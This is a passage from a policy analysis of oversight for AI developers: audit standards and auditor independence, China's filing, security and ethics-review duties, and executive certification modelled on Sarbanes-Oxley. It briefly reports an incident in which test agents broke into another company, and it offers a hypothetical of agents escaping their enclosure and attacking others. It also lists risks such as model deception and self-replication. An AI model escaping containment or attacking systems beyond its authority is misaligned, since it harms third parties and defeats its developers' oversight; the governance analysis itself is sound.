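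### A standard to audit against

Auditors need rules for how to do an audit and criteria for what counts as a good result. For the rules, Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards. These cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and document conclusions, but they don't specify how often a filter may miss a request for help with a biological weapon.

Illinois law mostly has auditors judge a developer against its own framework. Suppose one company promises to delay any model whose filter misses more than 1% of dangerous requests, and another sets its limit at 10%. If both release a model whose filter misses 5%, only the first has broken its framework, although both models pose the same danger to the public. The auditor can criticise the second company's controls but has no official standard under which 10% is too high.

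The accord could improve on this if the companies agree on common minimum standards. They have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord prescribes no single testing method. Common standards would let customers compare audits. But because the companies would be writing the standards they must meet, they might set them no higher than the least careful signatory will accept.

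A government agency or standards body could set stricter criteria, but nobody yet knows which test scores correspond to real danger. It could more easily set criteria for governance, such as whether the risk officer can stop a release, because an auditor can check those without better methods for evaluating models.

### Finding qualified auditors

Few people have both the technical and the assurance skills that these audits require. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. She also wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, state what they left out, and face independent quality review. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably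 benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

Accountants and AI certifiers have begun to combine their work. Desai cites a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents). It pairs a standard examination of how a company protects data with technical tests repeated every quarter. This suits a product whose behaviour changes with each update, but is less obviously suited to determining whether a frontier developer's board receives honest reports.

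California passed two laws in 2026 on the auditors themselves, SB 813 on verification bodies and AB 1405 on registering auditors. Registration can show customers which auditors are available and give officials a place to record complaints. It doesn't prove competence unless the state also tests for it or removes auditors whose work is poor. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let certified developers use their certificates as a defence in some injury lawsuits. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Krawiec raises a similar objection to giving companies credit for compliance programmes.

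Cato prefers to let developers choose auditors without a government licence, because it thinks licensing has well-known pitfalls. The field is so small that a strict licence could leave developers with almost nobody to hire. But Cato's approach relies on the market to punish bad auditors, which will be hard if their reports stay secret, as the accord allows.

### Who pays

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the developer chooses and presumably pays its auditor. This may influence even an honest auditor, who may accept a narrow scope, describe a serious failure as an opportunity for improvement, or give the company another month to find a missing document. X's change of auditor under the Digital Services Act shows why an audit firm might worry about losing a client.

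The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with several hundred factories. Normally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

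The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement at a chimney than a judgement about whether a risk officer has real authority. The experiment is still strong evidence that the same profession can produce much more honest reports under different rules.

Illinois already has part of what a similar system would need. Large developers must pay the emergency management agency a share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that levy, have the agency assign an auditor to each developer, and pay a second team to re-examine a few findings each year. Because so few firms are qualified, random assignment might sometimes pick one that already advises the developer or its main competitor, so the agency would need to screen for conflicts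 first. Developers would also object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their most sensitive work. The Act already lets them impose security rules on auditors they choose, and the same rules could apply to assigned auditors.

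## Internal security responsibility systems in China

Chinese officials review many AI services before or soon after their public release, without relying on a private audit. The company that runs a service is responsible to the state for the service's security and content. It must organise itself to meet these responsibilities and file documents describing how it has done so. China had no unified national AI law in October 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), so these duties are spread across rules for different kinds of service.

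### Primary responsibility

All of these systems are based on the principle of primary responsibility (*zhuti zeren*). Whoever runs an activity must keep it safe and cannot shift that duty to a supplier, a user or an inspector who missed a problem. China's Work Safety Law applies the same principle to mines and factories.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political content as well as for hacking. For online services, the principle therefore covers both, while EU and US laws mostly treat them separately. A company is responsible for preventing its chatbot from giving instructions for making a poison, and also from giving an account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also an office of the Communist Party.

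Primary responsibility makes the company answerable to the state but doesn't specify who reports to whom within the company. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the head of compliance reports directly to the management body and has some protection from dismissal. The Chinese AI rules require neither and don't mention a board committee.

### The internal systems companies must have

The fullest list of internal systems is in the 2021 provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022. They apply to feeds, search rankings and delivery dispatch, and also to algorithms that generate content. In the translation published by a Stanford project, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 7 requires management systems and technical measures for:

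- examining how the algorithms work
- technology ethics review
- user registration
- checking information before it spreads
- security assessment and monitoring
- responding to security incidents
- data security and personal information
- countering telecoms and online fraud

The company must also have specialised staff and technical support suited to the scale of its service. Under Article 8, it must regularly check its algorithms, models, data and results. The provisions do not require independence from the business, so a company could give all this work to one team under the head of product. Two content reviewers would look inadequate for 50 million users, but the provisions set no ratio of staff to users that an inspector could use to decide how many would be enough.

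The 2022 provisions on deep synthesis, which cover AI that generates or alters text, sound and images, repeat most of this list. They also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to the service provider (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). If a start-up builds a face-swapping app with another company's tools, both companies must review the algorithm regularly. They must also assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, either themselves or through a professional body.

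The 2023 generative AI measures added content rules and made providers responsible for what their models generate, but they contain no comparable list of internal systems. A chatbot company gets most of its organisational duties from the two earlier sets of provisions. *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024) exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore not cover an internal test like the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although other laws would cover the break-in.

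The newest rules apply to human-like AI services, such as virtual companions that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and exclude work assistants and customer service. Providers must have systems for algorithm review, ethics review, content management, data security and emergencies. They must also assess safety before launch, after significant technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

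The assessment includes whether the company recognises suicidal users and intervenes, how it protects children, and whether it has fixed earlier faults. Provincial officials review the assessment reports every year and may inspect a company that failed to carry out an assessment. The CAC's offices also check the algorithm filing annually, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

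A provider may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of its service. This clause affects management more than any list of required systems does, because it restricts the company's goals. If a product team earned bonuses for the hours that lonely users spend with a virtual partner, an inspector could use the bonus plan as evidence of a prohibited goal.

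### Named managers and personal fines

The Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to almost any company that runs a network or an online service. Article 23 requires these companies to have internal security management systems and operating procedures, and to designate people responsible for cybersecurity. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, must also have a specialised security management body and run background checks on the people in charge of it, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

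The amendment also added an article on AI, but the article gives tasks to the state, such as supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* observes that the article contains no mechanism for carrying out these tasks. The article therefore creates no new internal duties for developers.

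The higher fines matter more. The table uses the amendment text given in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

| | Missing internal security systems | Failing to stop or remove prohibited content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Company refuses to correct it, or the case is more serious | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
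| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | No separate level |
| Particularly severe consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 2 million to 10 million yuan |
| Maximum fine for a responsible manager | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |

For an ordinary violation, the maximum fine for mishandling prohibited content is ten times the maximum for missing security systems. The maximum may also be higher for content violations in the most serious cases. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) interprets the 10 million yuan maximum (about $1.43 million) for security failures as applying only to critical infrastructure operators, and the limit for everyone else as 2 million yuan. The law's wording seems to allow the higher fine for any operator, but the only example it gives is critical infrastructure losing a major function, which a chatbot company would rarely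 cause.

Personal fines give a security manager a good reason to put her objections in writing. But they apply to managers who are "directly responsible", and a company could designate someone who has no power to delay a launch. Officials would then fine her rather than the person who overruled her, unless they investigated how the company made its decisions.

### Ethics committees that can stop research

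China's requirement for ethics committees comes closer than its other requirements to creating an internal body with real power over AI development. The general rules of 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, require every organisation that does ethically problematic research to have a committee. The rules cover human genetic engineering, AI models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life. Each committee must have at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation.

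In April 2026, ten government departments published measures specifically for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) interprets them as requiring a committee at every company that develops AI. This reading is somewhat too strong, because the measures, as translated in the same article, allow an organisation without a committee to use an outside service centre.

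Suppose a company wants to develop an agent that decides by itself when to close valves in a chemical plant. Under the 2026 measures:

1. The project leader gives the committee a plan that describes the algorithm, the data, the tests and the expected users. She adds a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.
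3. Within 30 days, unless the case is complex, the committee approves the project, requires changes or rejects it.
4. If the project is on an official list of high-risk activities, experts organised by the government examine the committee's opinion. The committee must base its final decision on theirs.
5. The committee reviews a listed project again at least every six months, and other projects generally every year. It may suspend or end them.

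The Chinese committee can stop a project before training begins, while the EU Code of Practice does not give its independent risk executive a comparable power to stop a release. These measures apply to research as well as to public services, so they fill part of the gap left by the exemption in the generative AI measures.

The company must provide the committee with staff, offices and money and ensure that it can work independently, but the company still runs the committee that judges its projects. The people proposing a project also usually make the first decision about whether it poses an ethical risk. If they describe the risk as no greater than those of daily life, two committee members can approve the project under a simplified procedure, though any doubt or disagreement sends it to the full committee.

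Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, reports that the high-risk activities include systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, mental states or health. They also include models that can sway public opinion, so government experts could re-examine a project for its political effects as well as its physical dangers. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which introduces a translation of the earlier draft, says the committees' task is to confirm that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

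### A chatbot goes through filing

Providers document these duties in filings that officials can read. Filing applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly those through which people can express opinions or organise. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), describes filing as a duty under both the recommendation and the deep synthesis provisions. In practice, the provider of a chatbot open to the public will probably need to file.

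A company in China that has built a chatbot on its own model goes through two related procedures, one for the algorithm and one for the generative AI service.

In the algorithm filing form, the company explains how it fulfils its primary responsibility. It names a dedicated algorithm security body and the person in charge, and describes the body's staff and duties. It attaches its internal rules on self-assessment, monitoring, security incidents, violations and ethics review. It then writes a self-assessment report covering the algorithm's data, how it works, its risks and the controls on them. The company also drafts a short description for the public.

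The company must submit its filing within 10 working days of starting the service. Officials then have 30 working days to grant it if the materials are complete, or to refuse it with reasons if they are not. The company must display its filing number in the app and report any change within 10 working days. If it used false documents to obtain the filing, officials can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, impose a fine.

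The second procedure is much closer to a licence, because the company normally waits for approval before launch. The company sends the CAC's provincial office a security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can test the chatbot themselves before the file goes to the national CAC.

The company bases its security assessment on GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI security that took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but a company that ignored it would have to convince officials by other means. The standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024, which contained these tests:

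- From a bank of at least 2,000 questions, staff sample at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- From a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, staff sample at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
- From another bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, staff also sample at least 300, and the model may refuse at most 5%.

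A model could therefore answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The third test prevents a company from passing the second by making its chatbot refuse almost everything about Chinese politics. The EU's rules for hiring tools lack such pass marks, which are easier to set in China because the state has decided which answers it wants.

The CAC counted 302 generative AI services that had completed this filing by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. The total rose by about 15 services a month to 346 by the end of March 2025, and has grown since. These figures show that many companies can produce the documents, but they don't measure how much authority the companies' security bodies have.

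The procedure resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation in that an agency approves the company's own rules, but Chinese officials control much more of the rules' content. The public sees only a summary, so outsiders cannot compare a company's conduct with its internal rules in the way the Midas Project compared OpenAI's conduct with its published framework.

### Campaigns, summonses and penalties

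Chinese regulators often enforce through campaigns, in which companies must inspect themselves and correct faults within a few months. A campaign that began in April 2025 targeted misuse of AI, including services that had skipped filing. The CAC reported in June that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. The number of products suggests that officials look for unfiled services, but it provides little evidence of how filed companies manage themselves.

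Officials can also summon a company's leaders to a meeting and tell them what to change. The rules on human-like AI allow this when a service has significant safety risks or has had an incident. Officials can summon the chief executive without going to court, which makes the process somewhat like bank supervision, but the public may never learn what they demanded.

Regulators have imposed the best-known AI penalties for prohibited content or missing filings, and have addressed internal systems mainly when ordering corrections. In 2024, the CAC's office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, acted against a company whose AI writing website had generated prohibited content. It issued a warning, suspended the writing function for 15 days, and ordered the company to strengthen its content review and internal management rules. Regulators would probably not have noticed a company with equally poor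 rules but no prohibited output. Missing systems have led to penalties more often in ordinary cybersecurity cases, where police have warned or fined hacked organisations for lacking security procedures or a person responsible for security.

The fines specific to AI are small. Under the algorithm provisions, a company that lacks the systems in Article 7 first gets a warning and a deadline. It risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000) only if it refuses to comply or the circumstances are grave. The human-like AI measures set a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, for violations that harm someone's life or health. Other laws allow far larger fines. In 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data, and two of its executives 1 million yuan each.

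Losing the right to operate is the more serious threat for a large developer. Regulators can suspend a service, and app stores must check a companion app's assessment and filing before listing it. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the new rules approached. That was a change to products, but a company can disable a feature on legal advice without giving its safety staff more influence.

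### Content control and frontier risks

Some duties serve both political control and safety, so it is more useful to classify the duties than whole laws.

| Duty | Political and content control | Safety of users and systems | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists, content review and refusal tests | Main purpose | Partial, for example on violence | Not the purpose |
| Named security managers and incident response | Yes | Yes | Could help, but has no specific test |
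| Safety assessment of human-like AI | Partial | Main purpose | No |
| Ethics committees | Yes, for models that sway opinion | Yes | Partial, through control of autonomous systems |

The 2024 technical document underlying the generative AI standard lists 31 risks, which do not include help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", and most of the rest concern discrimination, business conduct and individual rights. An October 2023 draft told providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse to make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

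Voluntary documents now clearly address frontier risks. A national standards committee included loss of control and weapons misuse in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed industry commitments on testing for severe risks and creating internal safety structures.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes loss of control, deception and self-replication in its definition of catastrophic and existential risks. Where harm could be widespread and irreversible, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and the ability to shut a system down. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as Chinese and foreign researchers.

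The same report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing because they have already caused considerable harm. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as insufficiently understood. It also states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country. Chinese developers have no legal duty to follow its advice, whereas large developers in California must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks and follow it.

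### Organisational change, paperwork or political control

Supporters see the rules as building responsibility into companies. A Chinese commentary translated in CSIS's *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理* praises the algorithm provisions as the first of their kind in the world and a positive response to public concern. Geopolitechs argues that the ethics measures turn general principles into a working system that officials can audit, with committees inside organisations and the state in final control. Both readings of the texts are plausible, but neither source provides evidence that a committee has rejected a profitable project.

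The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the human-like AI measures as unclear about which companies they bind. They propose separating the duties of direct and indirect providers and requiring risk tests in advance, so that regulation moves from formal compliance to rules that fit the actual risk. Separating these duties would help when a companion app runs on another company's model, which is common. The app company can monitor its users' distress, but only the model's developer can retrain the model to respond better.

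The political objection is harder to answer with better drafting. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft of those measures with laws in New York and California. Xin finds that the American laws mostly leave the relationship to the user and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while China builds social values into the design of the service. She thinks the Chinese approach protects vulnerable people more fully. A critic could reply that the same internal systems let the state decide what an AI companion may discuss with an adult who is in no danger.

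Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang doubts that the rules constrain the industry as much as they seem to. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that Chinese regulators are strict about information control but otherwise lenient, because the government wants its AI companies to grow. The small fines fit her argument, as does the practice of correcting a company before punishing it, though a regulator mainly interested in safety might also correct first. If she is right, cosmetic compliance is most likely in the parts of a filing unrelated to politics.

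In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also describes information control as the central goal, but he thinks the rules have given officials expertise and tools, such as the algorithm registry, that they can reuse. This seems the best argument for taking the filings seriously as safety governance. A company that already has a security body, a bank of test questions and a regulator reading the results could add a test for help with biological weapons fairly quickly. But the CAC would have to require that test, and the security body would need experts who know which answers are dangerous.

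## Executive certification on the Sarbanes-Oxley model

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify the reports their companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This commits them before anything goes wrong, whereas Chinese regulators can fine a security manager afterward. An AI version would require a chief executive to certify the company's safety work.

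### Sections 302, 404 and 906

Section 302 of the Act covers the statement that goes with each quarterly and annual report. In FindLaw's copy of the text, the two officers certify that:

- they have reviewed the report
- as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and the financial statements fairly present the company's condition
- they are responsible for the internal controls, and designed them so that others in the company bring them material information
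- they evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and the report gives their conclusions
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls
- the report states whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation

The officers certify the accounts only based on what they know, but their statements about controls have no such qualification. An officer may be honestly mistaken about a fraud in a distant subsidiary, but she has also certified that she designed a system for keeping her informed of such things.

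Section 404 also requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and the company's auditor must "attest to, and report on" that assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012) traces the controversy over this section to complaints about its cost for small companies. Many of these companies no longer need the auditor's attestation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, a summary of the current text.

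In *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) stress that section 404 mainly forces companies to disclose weaknesses. It relies on investors and lawsuits to make them fix the problems. Of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006, 59% had fixed it within a year, but 30% were still reporting the same weakness after three years.

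The criminal penalties are in section 906, which requires a second, shorter certificate. Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets a maximum penalty of a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the officer certifies it "willfully", which courts usually take to mean that the officer also knew this was illegal. An officer who carelessly signs without reading the report does not commit either crime.

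### Signatures further down the company

The finance chief of a company with offices in thirty countries cannot check every invoice, so many companies use sub-certifications, in which managers sign for their own part of the business. A sales manager in Madrid might confirm that he has made no unrecorded side agreements with customers. The regional controller collects his statement and a dozen others, asks about any exceptions, and signs her own statement for the finance chief. The Act does not require these lower-level signatures, but section 302's clause on bringing information to the officers gives the officers good reason to ask for that information in writing.

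At an AI developer, the risk officer could likewise ask the head of biological testing to confirm, before the chief executive signs, that her team ran every planned test and reported every result. If her manager had deleted the worst results, she would have to lie in writing or refuse to sign. The risk officer would find a refusal hard to ignore because he has to sign next.

However, the chain of certifications is only as reliable as the people at the bottom of it. People who receive the same form every quarter may sign it without thinking, and a manager who is already hiding something may be willing to sign a false one.

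### Evidence from the $75 million threshold

The best-designed study of section 404 compares companies just above and just below a size limit that regulators set. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying. Companies close to the limit are much alike, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the law.

Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared small companies that had to comply with Section 404 with those that did not, and found that those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings. But Coates and Srinivasan report that compliance made their 2004 audit fees 86% higher. The increase was about $528,000 for the average firm, or about 0.4% of its market value of about $135 million. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

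Officers on both sides of the limit had to sign under sections 302 and 906, so these results don't measure the effect of their signatures. The two groups differed in the assessment of controls and the auditor's work on it. The results also come from small companies in the first year, when everyone was still learning. Large companies spent an average of $5.9 million on section 404 that year, by one estimate, and costs fell by 15 to 40% in the second year, according to surveys. They fell by roughly another quarter after regulators relaxed the audit rules in 2007.

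There is little direct evidence on the effect of executive certification. Coates and Srinivasan cite one study in which share prices responded to the certifications and another in which they did not. They conclude that the quality of financial reporting seems to have improved after the Act, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement is weak. Stock exchanges changed their rules at about the same time, investors had just lost a great deal of money, and the Act covered nearly every large US company at once, leaving few comparable companies outside it.

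The review's findings on disclosure are less encouraging. Among companies that later had to make a material correction to their accounts, only 32.4% had previously reported a material weakness. Those that had reported one were then more likely to face lawsuits, SEC sanctions and the departure of managers than those that had not. The researchers' explanation is that managers who had reported nothing could plausibly claim they had not known. Executive certification at AI developers could easily reward non-disclosure in the same way.

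Certified controls also did little to reveal banks' most dangerous decisions before the 2008 crisis. Bear Stearns received a clean audit report in late January 2008 and failed about six weeks later. Controls over financial reporting are meant to make the accounts accurate, but a bank can accurately record a disastrous investment. A developer could likewise keep excellent records of its tests on a model it should not release.

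### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The case concerned a $2.7 billion overstatement of earnings, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Scrushy blamed his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case* reported. In June 2005, a jury in his home city acquitted him on every count, including false certification.

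Lawyers disagreed about what Scrushy's acquittal meant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the defence lawyer Charna Sherman said the verdict clearly showed that the law lacked teeth. John Coffee, a securities law professor, thought that a jury in a neutral city, with some business experience, would have convicted quickly. He also pointed out that false certification was only one of 36 counts. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* adds that jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form.

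Coffee's explanation is more convincing, since other juries were convicting chief executives at the time. But the case shows how little the certificate added for prosecutors. If jurors doubted that Scrushy knew about the fraud, they also had to doubt that he knowingly signed a false report, and if they were sure he knew, the fraud charges would have been enough.

Criminal penalties for false certification might add more for AI than they did for financial reporting. Defrauding investors was already a crime before 2002, but releasing a poorly tested model is generally not, so a false statement about the tests might be the only charge available. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive knew.

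Civil cases need less proof, and Scrushy fared much worse in them. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and a court found him liable for $2.88 billion in 2009, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

### SB 1047's signed statement

California came close to requiring AI developers to certify their compliance with SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The June version would have required most developers of covered models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they complied with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign.

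Amendments in August removed the threat of perjury charges. The final bill kept a yearly statement, now submitted to the attorney general, and required another within 30 days of using or releasing a model. It also required a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including what the officer had read. That was a good idea because an official could check the description against the company's records without having to judge the model.

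The rest of the design was weaker. The chief technology officer often runs the research that creates the risk, so the bill would have let her certify her own work. The statement could also arrive up to 30 days after a release, too late to stop it. And the signer would have had to confirm that the company had taken "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts normally decide that question after an accident, with far more information than she would have had.

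Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Its successor, SB 53, does not require executives to certify compliance. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, so if legislators added a certification requirement now, executives would mainly be certifying compliance with rules their own companies wrote.

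### New York's cybersecurity certificate

Since 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the firms it supervises to certify annually that they comply with its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500. The department also houses the state's new AI office.

At first a firm had only one form to sign. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that a firm could not certify a year in which it had found any non-compliance, however minor and however quickly it had fixed the problem. A firm that looked hard for faults was therefore less able to sign than one that had not looked. Since the department amended the rule, a firm has had to choose between two documents:

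- a certification that it materially complied
- an acknowledgement that it did not, which lists the sections it breached, describes how badly, and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are complete

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign whichever document the firm chooses. The certification needs no attachments, but the firm must keep the supporting records for five years in case examiners ask for them, as JD Supra pointed out before the first deadline.

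SIFMA and BPI (2023), two financial trade associations, objected that the department's draft amendments added duties on matters such as disaster recovery and data retention without limiting them to cybersecurity, even though the security officer has to certify compliance with the whole regulation. The objection was fair, because a security officer can check who has access to a server but may know little about the plan for reopening a flooded office. An AI risk officer would be in the same position if she had to certify the physical security of data centres that another executive runs.

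Many of the regulation's requirements are concrete enough to certify. For example, an examiner can tell from a computer's settings whether a firm has fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires staff to prove their identity in two ways when they log in. National Securities Corporation had not done so when it certified compliance for 2019, and in 2021 the department fined it $3 million in a case that included the false certificate.

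### Mark Zuckerberg's signature

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, a major AI developer, already has to sign certificates of this kind, though for privacy. The requirement comes from a 2019 settlement with the FTC, which had alleged that the company, then called Facebook, broke an earlier privacy order. Under the new order, Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company complies with the required privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the whole order. The company's designated compliance officers must do the same independently of him. The FTC (2019) described this as individual accountability, because a false certificate could bring Zuckerberg and the officers civil and criminal penalties.

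The order also protects the compliance officers who sign alongside Zuckerberg. Only an independent privacy committee of the board can remove them, so he cannot dismiss one who refuses to certify. The protections in the EU's Digital Services Act and the Code of Practice are not quite as strong.

It is hard to tell how well certification has worked. In 2023 the FTC tried to tighten the order again, alleging that Meta had not fully complied, and published a *Proposed Decision and Order* with new restrictions. Meta disputed the allegations. The certificates did not settle whether Meta was complying, although the order also required an outside assessor, who gave the FTC more information than the signatures alone.

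### A sample certificate for a frontier developer

Suppose a state asked the chief executive of a large frontier developer to sign the following:

> For the year ending 31 December 2027, I certify that:
>
> 1. I have read our frontier AI framework and every catastrophic risk assessment we completed.
> 2. We followed the framework in all material respects, except as the annex describes.
> 3. Before each release, the board's safety committee received every written objection to it from our risk officer or internal auditor.
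> 4. We have procedures to bring serious safety warnings to me within 24 hours, and we tested them in the past 90 days.
> 5. Our tests can detect the dangerous capabilities the framework covers.
> 6. Our safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

| Sentence | Evidence the signer needs | Is there a settled criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The documents, and a record of when she read them | Yes |
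| 2 | A check of each release and security decision against the framework | Partly. The framework is the standard, but "material" has no agreed meaning in AI safety |
| 3 | A register of objections, committee minutes, and confirmation from the risk officer and auditor | Yes |
| 4 | Message logs, and the results of an unannounced drill | Partly. She can time a warning, but has no agreed test of which warnings are serious |
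| 5 | Proof that test scores track what real attackers could do | No |
| 6 | A measure of the remaining risk, and a limit that somebody had the authority to set | No |

A finance chief has much more to rely on than an executive certifying AI risk controls would. Accounting rules tell her when to record a sale. Courts have spent decades defining "material", which roughly means whatever a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For her controls, she can use a framework that US accounting and finance bodies published in the early 1990s, which the PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* describes. The PCAOB, the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect auditors, had a staff of over 600 and a budget of $180 million when Coates and Srinivasan wrote. The nearest AI equivalent of the control framework, ISO/IEC 42001, lets each organisation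 set its own objectives.

An honest chief executive should therefore refuse to sign sentences 5 and 6. A less careful one would sign them after asking the lawyers to define "acceptable". It would be better to replace both with facts she can check, borrowing from section 302's duty to disclose deficiencies:

> 5. The annex contains the safety team's own account of what our tests may have missed. Nobody outside the team edited it.
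> 6. The annex lists the serious risks that we know remain, who accepted each one, and why.

These sentences make it difficult for the company to hide its own experts' doubts, though they don't promise that the models are safe. An auditor could verify most of the sentences by interviewing the safety team and comparing drafts.

Sentence 4 might be the most useful. Suppose engineers notice in May that test agents are reaching computers outside their enclosure and warn the head of research, who does nothing. The chief executive signs the certificate in June, and the agents attack another company in July. Without the certificate, she could say that nobody had told her. But she has certified that serious warnings reach her within a day, so investigators would ask for evidence of the drill. If no drill took place, the certificate is false. If one did and the real warning still failed to reach her,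 the procedure failed but her statement was true, and a criminal charge would be inappropriate.

### Attention, paperwork and blame

The easiest benefit to obtain from a certificate is that it makes a busy executive pay attention to something she might otherwise delegate. It also produces dated records, which California's attorney general would find useful in a case like the one against OpenAI.

The benefit for safety staff is probably larger. A risk officer who objects to a release can normally only try to persuade others. He gains leverage if the chief executive can't sign the certification without his statement. She could replace him with someone more compliant, so this works only if the law protects his job, as the Facebook order protects compliance officers, and requires any refusal to be reported to the board.

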